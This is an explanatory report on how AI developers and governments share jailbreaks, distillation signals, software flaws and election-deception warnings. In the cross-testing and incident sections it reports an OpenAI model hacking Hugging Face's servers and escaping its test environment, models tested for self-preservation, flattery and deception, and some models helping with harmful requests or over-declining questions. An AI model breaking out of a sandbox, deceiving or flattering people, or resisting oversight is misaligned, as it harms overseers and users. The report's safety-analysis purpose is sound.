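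- Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that could cause harm on a large scale. The Forum's examples are capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyberattacks, and model autonomy.

A capability warning can come from a company's own tests, before anyone has misused the model. If a developer finds that its new model can guide a beginner through a dangerous laboratory procedure, competitors training similar models would want to know what to test for.

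Before the agreement, the Forum tested sharing with work that its members were publishing anyway. It helped notify researchers at other companies about several jailbreaks that Anthropic published and about OpenAI's threat reports. The agreement lets members also share information they would never publish. The Forum's list of permitted uses allows a recipient to generate training examples to close a known safety gap, so a company could use a rival's jailbreak to train its own model to refuse similar requests.

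The Forum has published a summary of what members may share and how they may use it, but not the agreement itself or the items they have exchanged. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), details of the agreement's implementation and use are unclear. Keeping the items secret makes sense, since a public collection of working jailbreaks would help attackers. There is less reason to withhold the number of items exchanged, since the Tech Coalition publishes the number of signals that Lantern's members share without exposing any of them.

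### Six members

*Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), which the Forum's executive director gave to a congressional subcommittee on 4 June, lists six Forum members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, written after a bill on the subject appeared in late July 2026, gives the same list. When the Forum later released a system for rating jailbreaks, it printed statements from every member except Meta, but that isn't evidence that Meta has left.

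SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, which makes Grok, is the most obvious company missing from the Frontier Model Forum. No startups or smaller companies belong either. In February 2026 the Forum said it intended to try sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of the most advanced models. In May it was still "working to expand" the exchange, and it has not named any company that has joined a pilot.

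Small developers may need the exchange more than its members do. A company with a handful of safety staff can't look for jailbreaks on Google's scale, and it would gain a lot from a ready-made collection. But each new recipient is another place a dangerous item could leak from, so the Forum has a reason to expand slowly.

### What the Forum reports about its first year

In a short progress update on 16 February 2026, the Forum said that members had "successfully shared" information covered by the agreement, and gave security vulnerabilities, jailbreak repositories and improved safety protocols as examples. It said this had supported members' efforts to make their models safer. In May it went a little further and credited the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

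The Forum doesn't disclose how many items members shared, how many members contributed, how long items took to arrive, or any safeguard that a company fixed as a result. Its statements would be true whether members exchanged new jailbreaks daily or two or three companies had each uploaded one large file.

The most specific result concerns dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. For example, a defender or an attacker could ask how a piece of malware spreads. The Forum used the agreement to develop guidance on how models should answer such prompts, along with datasets for testing them. This takes longer than passing on a warning, but a good test set can be useful long after a particular jailbreak has stopped working.

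| Test | What the Forum has disclosed | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Specific enough? | Members have shared jailbreak repositories, which a recipient can try on its own model | Whether the other items are equally specific |
| Delay | Nothing | How long items take to arrive, and how long fixes take |
| Relevant recipients | Six members | Whether each item reaches all six, and whether any non-member takes part |
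| Lawful to act? | Yes, for nine kinds of safety and security work | How often lawyers hold an item back |
| Outcome | "Concrete" improvements | What they were, and at which companies |

The Forum passes the first test for at least some of the information it shares. The unreported delays matter more for threats than for jailbreaks, because testers can still use an old jailbreak to check whether a new model has the same weakness.

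The exchange may well involve more than the Frontier Model Forum has made public. The Forum's *Publications* page, which runs to 31 July 2026, contains no progress update on sharing after February. In May the Forum promised to publish further lessons "over the coming months".

### Why a jailbreak is harder to share than a hash

A company can check a hash against its files in a fraction of a second and get a clear answer, but whether a jailbreak works depends on the model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports the results of running the same attacks under the same conditions on four advanced models. The tests found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weakest models and none against the two strongest. The developers of the weakest models could have used those results immediately, whereas the developers of the other two would have learned only that their safeguards held.

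After a positive test, the recipient usually has to adjust the filters around the model or train the model differently, then check that it still answers legitimate questions. Blocking the exact wording achieves little, because an attacker can rephrase it. So even if a warning arrives the same day, the fix may take much longer.

Sharing a jailbreak is also riskier than sharing a list of hashes, which is of limited use to an offender if it leaks. A leaked jailbreak may work without changes, and the record of a successful test may include the dangerous answer. The sender can leave out the answer and describe the method in general terms, which makes a leak less harmful but gives the recipient less to test. The Forum wants to develop tools that it considers too sensitive to release publicly but can share with developers.

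Sharing capability findings also puts a company at a commercial disadvantage. A company that warns its competitors about an unreleased model reveals that the model exists and roughly how good it is. The competitors might also guess when it will launch and bring forward their own releases. The company could remove its name from the warning, but in a group of six the others could probably guess the source. It could also wait until the launch, but by then a competitor may have released a model with the same problem.

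Companies also need to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. Until recently they had no agreed way to compare them, according to Amazon's Hart Rossman in Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. The framework scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how much capability an attacker gains
- how broad that capability is
- how easily someone could put the jailbreak to use
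- how easily someone could discover it

Anthropic had earlier drafted its own severity scale with its Glasswing partners, a group of organisations it gave early access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. A common scale is more useful for sharing jailbreaks than one company's scale, because the recipient can sort incoming jailbreaks without redoing the sender's assessment.

The Forum's framework covers only jailbreaks related to cyberattacks, so a company that shares a jailbreak related to biology still has to explain in its own words how serious it is. The Forum has not yet shown that different assessors rate the same jailbreak similarly. It plans to test this and is taking comments on the first version of the framework until 21 December 2026.

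### Distillation and the signals that would expose it

Distillation should be a good case for sharing, because the same customer may be copying several companies' models at once. The companies have also published more about it than about most other threats. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the US national security think tank CNAS, reports that Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in total. It cites an estimate that these exchanges totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, the small units of text that models process.

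CNAS compares this with the estimated 6.4 billion tokens DeepSeek used for one stage of training its R1 model. It claims that even a third of the extracted text would be larger "by orders of magnitude", but by its own figures, a third would be about 8 to 21 times larger. That is still a lot of training data, though the total doesn't show how much of it was useful.

The customers behind these campaigns usually buy access from resellers rather than sign up under their own names. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. The network mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers and replaced each banned account with a new one. It also spread its traffic across Anthropic's service and the cloud platforms that offer Claude.

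Each company sees only its own part of a campaign. For example, a customer might send 30,000 suspicious requests a day, split equally among three developers. If each developer investigates only when it sees 20,000, none of them will investigate. If they compared the payment details behind the requests, they might discover that one customer sent them all.

CNAS identifies four kinds of data that companies could usefully share. It also describes how attackers hide the first three. Rewording is an obvious way to get around the fourth.

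| Shared data | What a recipient could do | How an attacker could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Account indicators, such as an email address or payment method | Search its customer records for the same details | Buy new credentials |
| Network origins, such as an internet address | Look for requests from the same place | Switch between addresses that honest customers also use |
| Behaviour patterns, such as many accounts using one template | Look for similar behaviour under other names | Mix the requests with ordinary traffic |
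| Hashed prompts | Check whether it has received the same prompts | Reword the prompts |

The speed of sharing would matter as much as the detail. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A monthly meeting could help companies understand such a campaign afterward, but they would need to exchange information faster to interrupt one.

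CNAS proposes a shared database of hashes modelled on GIFCT's. Members would hash suspicious prompts and look for matches to spot a campaign without showing each other their customers' prompts. The idea is attractive because resellers can disguise where a prompt came from but still have to send the prompt itself to the model.

But the comparison with GIFCT is limited, because people share copies of the same terrorist video, while a distiller wants varied answers and so has good reason to vary the prompts. Exact hashes would miss a reworded prompt, and looser matching would flag more innocent customers.

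Even a perfect match wouldn't prove that a customer was copying a model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* describes the common methods, such as asking a model to explain its reasoning or to grade another model's answers, and notes that each can also be harmless. A university researcher and a competitor might send the same prompt, so a company would also need to consider the account's volume and behaviour, just as Lantern's members have to investigate before they ban anyone.

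Some of the most useful data belongs to companies that run other developers' models. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon, and Anthropic may see little or nothing of it. Amazon is a member of the Forum, but membership doesn't override its promise to cloud customers that it won't share their prompts or the model's answers with the model's developer.

Routing services such as OpenRouter pass customers' requests to several developers. They may know which customer sent a request when the developer sees only the router's credentials, but they don't belong to the Forum. CNAS wants the Forum to admit them for work on distillation, and argues that they would have a reason to cooperate because their business depends on access to the developers' models.

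### Bloomberg's report and Meserole's testimony

Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported on 6 April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing signs of distillation through the Forum. OpenAI confirmed on the record that it was taking part, according to The Star's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026). Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

Two months later, Meserole described much more limited cooperation to Congress. In spoken testimony quoted by Just Security, he said antitrust law had made members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it at all. A separate account of the hearing by Legis1 also says he blamed antitrust limits for the lack of talks on countermeasures.

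Both accounts can be true if the companies share information for detection but make no joint plans to stop the people they detect. One company might tell another that a pattern of requests suggests distillation. The recipient could then search its own service for that pattern and close any accounts that broke its terms. That would help counter distillation, even though the two companies had never discussed a response.

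Meserole's testimony rules out a broader reading of Bloomberg's report, which described the rivals as working together "to try to clamp down" on the practice. If members had not discussed countermeasures, they can't have agreed through the Forum to refuse the same customers or jointly limit access to new models. A fast, routine exchange of account details is also unlikely, though not impossible, because companies whose lawyers worry about a conversation would probably not let software send customer data to a competitor every few minutes.

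The Just Security article goes further than the testimony, saying that US companies "are not collaborating with each other to stop" distillation. Its authors had proposed antitrust legislation on AI security and support the current bill, so they have a reason to stress the legal obstacle. Meserole also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share. But OpenAI's confirmation is only weak evidence against the article's claim, because a company can take part in an exchange in which very little information is shared.

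It is unclear whether the exchange has prevented any copying. No member has published how many accounts it found using another company's information. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, has said Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model while developing Kimi K3. If he is right, at least one campaign succeeded despite the exchange. The exchange may still have stopped others or made them more expensive.

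### Testing each other's models

Two companies can also share safety findings without a central body. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models, and on 27 August they published their results. Each company relaxed some of its models' external safeguards so that the other could examine the models themselves. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

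Each company used its in-house tests. Anthropic tested for flattery of users, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, among other things. It found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to cooperate with harmful requests from simulated users. OpenAI tested resistance to jailbreaks, the handling of conflicting instructions, invented facts and deceptive behaviour. It found that the Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when they were uncertain, which reduced mistakes but made them less useful.

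These findings were more specific than most shared warnings because they concerned the recipient's own product. Anthropic didn't have to wonder whether a weakness that OpenAI found would also affect Claude. An outside tester is also less likely to share the blind spots of the team that built the model. The drawback is the amount of labour. Six companies that all tested one another would need 30 evaluations, and would have to repeat them for each new generation of models.

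The public results came late for the models' developers, after OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1. The companies may have shared urgent findings privately before then, so the actual delay may have been shorter. It is also hard to tell what the exercise changed. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 improved on several of the same problems, but it was already working on them and released the model before the joint results came out.

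An independent tester can avoid some of the awkwardness of rivals testing each other. The security leaderboard's testers applied one method to all four models, whereas developers have usually described their safeguards in their own terms. But an independent tester may not get the access that OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other, and it can't fix the flaws it finds.

Incidents involving the models themselves call for faster contact. During an evaluation in 2026, an OpenAI model hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Other developers run similar evaluations, so a description of how the model got out of the test environment would have let them check for the same weakness. They would have needed it within days, before their next tests. A list of the accounts or addresses involved would have been much less helpful.

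The Forum's agreement appears to permit such a warning, since it covers model autonomy and offensive cyberattacks. The Forum's February update came before the incident, so it can't show whether OpenAI sent a warning through the Forum. OpenAI could also have contacted its competitors directly. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's policy chief Chris Lehane, the company had been in talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind about safety for several weeks by mid-September. He didn't say that the talks included technical details of any incident.

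Lehane also said the three companies didn't need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety. This sounds very different from Meserole's testimony, but Lehane was speaking about safety in general. Distillation is more delicate under antitrust law because the people the companies want to keep out are often their commercial rivals.

### The planned standards body

Those talks were partly about setting up a new organisation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had discussed a standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordination on testing and auditing on 12 September 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on one with the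 other two companies.

Later that month, people familiar with the plan gave it a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. They had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

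As described in September, the authority would mainly write standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. None of this would send a jailbreak or an account indicator from one developer to another. Incident reports would contain useful information, but a competitor could act on it only if the authority passed it on, which the reported plan doesn't include.

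Common rules could still make sharing easier. If every company described incidents in the same format, a recipient could see more quickly whether its own models were at risk. Standard tests would also help companies compare capability findings. Meserole had advised Congress in June to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones. The authority could follow that advice by setting the format and leaving the exchange of data to the Forum.

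The companies modelled their plan on FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms and can fine or expel those that break its rules. But FINRA works under a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and most brokerage firms have to join by law. The planned authority would have neither advantage. By late September the companies had not decided what the authority could do to a member that failed to report an incident, or how it would persuade other developers to join.

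## Setting up new exchanges for security flaws found by AI

AI developers warn each other about flaws in their own models, but those models also find flaws in other people's software, often in large numbers. A warning about one of these flaws has to reach whoever maintains the software, sometimes a handful of volunteers, and then everyone who runs it. It has to arrive before an attacker finds the same flaw, perhaps with the same model. In 2025 and 2026 the US government and several groups of companies proposed new exchanges to speed up these warnings, but some are still only plans.

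### How coordinated disclosure works

Security researchers usually handle a new flaw through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder and the maintainer keep it secret until a fix is ready:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the maintainer.
2. The maintainer acknowledges the report, tries to reproduce the flaw and judges how serious it is.
3. The maintainer prepares a fix in private and agrees on a publication date with the finder.
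4. Distributors, which package the software for other users, may receive the fix early under an embargo, a promise to keep it secret until that date.
5. The maintainer publishes the fix and a description of the flaw, and users update.

The secrecy matters because attackers can compare a program's versions before and after a fix to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't updated. Hackers can now use AI to build a working attack on a newly discovered flaw within minutes, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). In March 2026 the security firm Mandiant reported that patches came an average of seven days after attackers had a working exploit.

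Much of the process depends on informal promises. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) advises maintainers to reply quickly, even if they have nothing to report, and to promise an assessment within two weeks only if they can manage it. GitHub, a site where many projects keep their code, offers a private space for discussing a flaw and preparing the patch. This space has no field for a disclosure date, so the finder and the maintainer have to agree on one in their messages.

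A surge in AI-generated reports strains the second step most, because people still do the checking. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) explains that a small group of volunteers and paid contractors reads each report and tries to reproduce the flaw before giving a verdict. Suppose a team can check 10 reports a week and starts receiving 25. After 12 weeks, 180 reports are waiting, and a new one will take 18 weeks to reach the front of the queue. If 15 of the 25 weekly reports were duplicates, a clearinghouse that removed them would stop the backlog from growing. It should still count the duplicates, because attackers are more likely to find a flaw that several people have found independently.

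### The PHP leak of October 2026

By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws known as PHP2Shell. Under the right conditions, the flaws let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in.

An outside audit found signs of one of the flaws in 2024. The PHP security team, which decides by consensus, could not agree on a fix, according to Greig (2026) in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. The options risked breaking existing software or creating new weaknesses, and nobody had yet shown that an attacker could use the flaw to run code. Work stalled and restarted for months.

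In 2026 researchers scanning PHP with AI tools found security flaws. A researcher at the security firm Calif reported them on 11 August, and OpenAI and the security firms Wiz and Trail of Bits also found them. The PHP Foundation, which funds some of PHP's developers, then made the fix its security staff's top priority. Distributors received the patch before disclosure, which The Hacker News reports is planned for 22 October.

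Details leaked on 20 October. Daubois (2026) recounts in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* that an anonymous post appeared on a technology forum and that screenshots of it spread after it came down. Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. Another security firm, watchTowr, then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. PHP brought the release forward by a day but couldn't publish immediately because it was still packaging the fix.

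The leak reached a huge audience within hours but gave server operators poor information. Daubois found that the rumours were right about the severity but wrong about most of the details people needed to act. They repeatedly presented one settings change as the fix and didn't mention the real stopgap.

Early on 21 October, the software security company Chainguard published packages containing the patch before the official release. The PHP Foundation accused it of breaking the embargo and letting any attacker study the fix while other users were still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of attacks justified the decision, but Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that the evidence doesn't support those reports. The Foundation had looked at several attack programs circulating the night before and found none that worked, although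 the internet company Cloudflare did report attempted attacks on the 21st. Even if Lorenc was right about the danger, publishing early protected Chainguard's customers but raised the risk for everyone else.

Sharing a fix with more distributors during an embargo allows more servers to update on the first day, but it also gives more people the chance to leak it.

Many servers never get the fix. A scan found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, and at least 758,000 of them, about 15%, openly showed a version too old to receive updates. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that roughly half of vulnerable systems might never get a patch. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that some owners who did update had to update again in November, when PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, including one left by an incomplete PHP2Shell fix.

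### Gold Eagle, the White House clearinghouse

In July 2026, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a group for AI developers and essential services. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage it, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley Rein. The three agencies want to stop companies from scanning the same software twice, confirm the flaws that AI finds, and get fixes first to the organisations that need them most.

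Anyone can report a flaw through VINCE, a disclosure platform at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Software analyses and ranks the reports, then passes them to analysts at the institute's coordination centre, CERT/CC, who may raise them with maintainers. CISA describes Gold Eagle as software for receiving reports, checking them and removing duplicates, which is much more modest than the White House's promise of speed and scale "never seen before".

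Gold Eagle was already receiving and prioritising flaws when it was announced, according to the White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026). The announcement gave no number of reports or fixes and named no member companies. Anthropic has said it will take part. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the group included developers of open-source AI models but did not say which ones, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

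Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure consultancy Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that researchers would keep reporting directly to maintainers whatever the clearinghouse did. The PHP case fits her prediction. Calif reported its findings four weeks after Gold Eagle's launch, and Greig does not mention Gold Eagle in describing what followed. Gold Eagle may have helped privately, but it could hardly have settled the argument that delayed the fix after 2024, because it coordinates work and does not direct companies to fix flaws (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026).

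Moussouris also warned that CERT/CC had too few analysts for a programme of this size. Unless CERT/CC gets more money, reports could wait there for weeks or months. A central store of unfixed flaws is also an obvious target for hackers, and a break-in at VINCE could expose many more flaws than the two exposed by the PHP leak.

The experts Cybersecurity Dive interviewed were more hopeful about the final stage, when a fix exists and users have to install it. Government agencies know which industries foreign hackers and criminals are targeting. A hospital that can't install fifty patches this week would benefit from knowing which three to install first, or how to protect equipment it can't patch.

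Gold Eagle also overlaps with exchanges that companies have built. The Linux Foundation set up Akrites with support from Anthropic and Microsoft, and IBM and Red Hat launched Lightwell. Chainguard created Athena with partners including Cisco, Cloudflare and JPMorgan Chase, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Lorenc expects a flowchart for each flaw, showing whom to tell in what order. Each additional notification could add delay and another chance of a leak. After the PHP dispute, some maintainers may also hesitate to trust Chainguard with flaws they haven't fixed.

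Gold Eagle relies on the 2015 cyber sharing law for legal protection, but Congress had extended that law only until 30 September 2026. Wiley Rein advised companies to also seek contractual protection in case the law lapsed or didn't cover everything they shared. A former government security chief told GovCIO Media & Research, in *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, that getting companies to participate could be one of the clearinghouse's biggest challenges.

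### The AI-ISAC and ANCHOR-CI

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC, a centre for sharing information about AI security threats across all sectors. It would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry. AI companies would probably use it to exchange threat information and brief the government. The government could then warn businesses about threats such as self-directing malware or a weakness in a widely used model.

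In February 2026 the AI-ISAC was still a plan. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described a draft memo with several options and no timetable, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had, and to design the center well enough that the industry wouldn't feel a need to build "a separate, parallel group". By August, companies had launched Akrites, Athena and Lightwell, so the chance to prevent separate groups had at least partly passed.

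ANCHOR-CI is the planned federal advisory council that would replace CIPAC, a 2006 framework for meetings between officials and infrastructure operators. It is a forum for discussion and has no announced data feed. In February 2026, Andersen said the council would allow working groups on particular topics, such as undersea cables, and give a voice to operators that had no clear place in the old framework, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Such groups could agree on who should receive a warning, but a company would still need another channel to send it.

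It is also unclear which part of the government will lead. In October President Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal work with AI firms, infrastructure operators and civil society. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) says CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project.

### Sharing AI failures that no patch can fix

Disclosing a security flaw works when a maintainer can repair the software. When an AI agent breaks into a computer it should not have reached, there may be no flaw for anyone to patch. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations led by the chipmaker NVIDIA, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) for such cases on 4 August 2026.

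Under the draft, companies would confidentially report AI security incidents and near-misses. They would notify any affected organisation and jointly analyse what went wrong, including in the model's safeguards, tools and human supervision. SAFE could then publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings. The security specialist Jacob Krell argues in Muncaster (2026), *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, that near-misses may be the most valuable reports. A company has little reason to publicise that its agent tried to cross a boundary and failed, but others running similar agents would want to know how it tried.

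An affected company that is notified promptly could use the information the same day. The joint analysis would take longer. As with jailbreaks, a failure in one company's agent might not occur in another's. The alliance has invited outside proposals for developing the rules, and its 120 organisations are backing a plan for an exchange that is not yet operating.

| | Members | Data | Delivery | Legal cover | Latest known status |
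|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-ISAC | None yet; meant for AI companies, infrastructure operators and government | AI threats, flaws and incidents | Undecided | Undecided | Draft memo, February 2026 |
| Gold Eagle | Mostly unnamed; Anthropic has committed | Software flaws and fixes | Reports through VINCE | 2015 cyber sharing law, while in force; possibly contracts | Receiving reports since July 2026; no results published |
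| ANCHOR-CI | None named; meant for officials and infrastructure operators | Discussion and advice | Meetings and working groups | Not announced | In development, February 2026 |
| SAFE | None yet; more than 120 organisations in the alliance behind it | AI incidents and near-misses | Confidential reports, then published guidance | Existing law and contracts; no special protection announced | Proposal, August 2026 |

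### Existing centres, an AI centre or a joint one

IT-ISAC wants the government to use existing centres. It argues that AI is only one of an attacker's many tools, and that nobody has built separate ISACs for phishing or malware. The government can already send AI threat intelligence to the existing centres, and each of them knows how a threat affects its own sector. The best reason for this option is speed, since a bank that already receives FS-ISAC's alerts wouldn't have to join anything new. But many flaws are in open-source software, whose volunteer maintainers rarely belong to an ISAC. IT-ISAC also has an interest in the outcome, because a new centre could compete with it for members and attention.

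A dedicated AI centre could bring together people from any sector who understand how models fail. It could also include developers outside the Frontier Model Forum's six members and give them a regular way to reach infrastructure operators. The main objection is that it would duplicate existing exchanges, and the same few specialists would have to read and contribute to another one. The government also spent at least six months discussing the AI-ISAC without settling on a design.

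*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues for a centre that combines government intelligence with what companies know. Intelligence agencies may learn that a hostile state is seeking help with a weapon, while a developer knows what its model can do and may see suspicious requests. Neither can judge the danger well alone. Hersman's example is a June 2026 dispute in which the government forced Anthropic to take down its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic said the trigger was a narrow jailbreak, and the models returned later that month after the two sides reached an agreement. Hersman thinks both sides had to improvise because they had no shared set of facts.

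The same dispute gives companies a reason to stay away, because a developer that reports a weakness to the government might fear another shutdown order. Lantern avoids this problem by excluding governments, which a joint centre can't do. Secrecy is another difficulty, because an employee cleared to read a classified warning may not be allowed to explain it to the engineers who could act on it.

For ordinary software flaws, money seems best spent on the existing channels. PHP's maintainers needed a way to settle a hard technical choice and more people who could write the fix, and another centre would have supplied neither. The case for a joint centre is stronger for biological weapons, because much of the evidence about who might misuse a model is secret. Hersman points out that companies and the government have no established way to share information about that risk.

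## Warning other companies about election deception

A software update can't correct a fake recording of a candidate, so companies that want to protect an election have to find the deception and warn each other quickly. In February 2024, twenty technology companies signed an accord in Munich promising to cooperate on this, and seven more joined later. But the best-documented warning of that election year began with one company's published threat report and concerned material the accord didn't cover.

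### The eight commitments

*A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (Munich Security Conference, 2024) covers convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that misrepresent candidates or election officials, or that mislead voters about when, where and how to vote. It does not cover written material or models meant mainly for business customers. Signatories committed to eight steps "through 2024".

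| | What each company promised | Who is on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Develop ways to identify AI-generated content, and work toward marking its own | Nobody |
| 2 | Assess its models for election risks | Nobody |
| 3 | Seek to detect deceptive content on its platforms | Nobody, unless it reads other companies' marks |
| 4 | Seek to deal appropriately with what it detects | Nobody |
| 5 | Share best practices, and explore ways to share tools or technical signals | Other companies |
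| 6 | Tell the public how it handles such content | The public |
| 7 | Keep consulting civil society groups and academics | Outside experts |
| 8 | Support public education about AI deception | The public |

Only the fifth commitment is mainly about helping other companies, and its wording is weak on the most important part, sharing technical signals. Signatories promised outright to share best practices, but they promised only to explore "pathways" for sharing signals. A company could keep that second promise by attending a meeting about a possible channel, without ever sending a signal.

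Besides lacking a shared database, the accord did not require companies to report incidents to each other or to an authority. Its only deadline was the end of 2024, and nobody was assigned to check compliance. One of its seven general goals was to evaluate the results collectively, but none of its eight commitments made this a specific task. In an early assessment, the Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute at New York University, called the pledges "entirely unenforceable".

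### What the signatories reported

Three months after the signing, policymakers and researchers were complaining that they had seen too little concrete action, according to CyberScoop. Some companies had announced plans, including TikTok, which said it would introduce reports on covert influence operations to share with the technology industry, according to Just Security.

Companies then had three opportunities to report their progress. Mark Warner, then chair of the US Senate's intelligence committee, wrote to them in May 2024. The accord's website published updates in September, and the Brennan Center sent its own request in December. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) found that 85% of signatories gave Warner some information, but fewer than half used either of the other opportunities. Twelve of the 27 signatories answered the Brennan Center.

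Timing may explain some of the silence. In correspondence released by the Brennan Center (2025), the request to Amazon is dated 18 December, with a statement due before 16 January. One signatory, TrueMedia, closed two days before that deadline. It had announced that it would open-source its deepfake-detection technology, which may have been more useful to other companies than a progress report.

Across the three opportunities, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the commitments. Their evidence varied widely. Google told Warner that it had put €25 million into a fund for fact-checkers and added election information panels to its services. X told him that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation, but named no specific measures. Stability AI, which makes image generators, cited its membership of the Content Authenticity Initiative as evidence that it had strengthened the industry's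 defences, but didn't describe anything it had contributed.

These results reflect what companies reported more than what they did. The Brennan Center accepted every claim as true and gave each company its best score from the three opportunities to report, which may overrate companies that wrote good letters. But it also rated companies that didn't report as having failed. According to the appendix to the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), 65.5% of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had filed no report. A company that sent its rivals dozens of useful warnings but ignored all three requests would have failed on every commitment.

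### Whether labels survive between services

A provenance label is attached to a file and records where the file came from. In principle, it is the fastest way for one company to warn another, because the label arrives with the upload.

Suppose someone makes a fake photograph of a candidate with one company's image generator and posts it on another company's social network. Voters will see a label only if the generator marks the image, the mark survives editing and compression, the network's software looks for that kind of mark, and the network displays a notice. If each step worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, about 41% of such images would carry a label.

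The accord names two kinds of mark. C2PA is a standard for signed metadata, a record attached to the file that reveals later tampering. A screenshot doesn't contain this record because it is a new file. Google's SynthID is a watermark hidden in the image itself. It is harder to lose, but a network needs the right detector to read it.

OPB's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024) reports that early in 2024 Meta planned to label images made with other companies' tools by reading invisible markers in them. The accord encouraged this but did not require it. Companies agreed to work toward marking realistic content "as appropriate", and the accord mentioned reading other companies' marks only as an example of what a platform might do. An image could therefore go unlabeled because either company had skipped an optional step.

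A company's detector may also recognise only that company's output. In August 2024 OpenAI used a classifier built to recognise images from its DALL·E 3 generator to check pictures posted by an Iranian influence operation. The classifier indicated that the pictures had not come from OpenAI's services, but they could still have been real photographs or the output of another company's generator.

The problem remained two years later. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Brennan Center tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026, and most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. This is indirect evidence about labels, because a chatbot may lack access to a detector that its developer uses elsewhere. Still, a voter who asks a chatbot about a suspicious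 picture can't rely on it to find the label.

Even a label that arrives intact shows only how someone made an image. An AI-generated picture of a candidate may be a joke, and under the accord, platforms should take care to protect satire. Labels also don't help against fake accounts that post ordinary text.

### How a Microsoft report led OpenAI to Iranian accounts

Influence operations often depend on fake accounts. The operators hide who they are and try to sway opinion through invented people or news sites. An AI developer may see the operators drafting comments, while a social network sees the comments appear under false names. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) places AI companies between "upstream" services, such as email providers, and "downstream" ones, such as social media.

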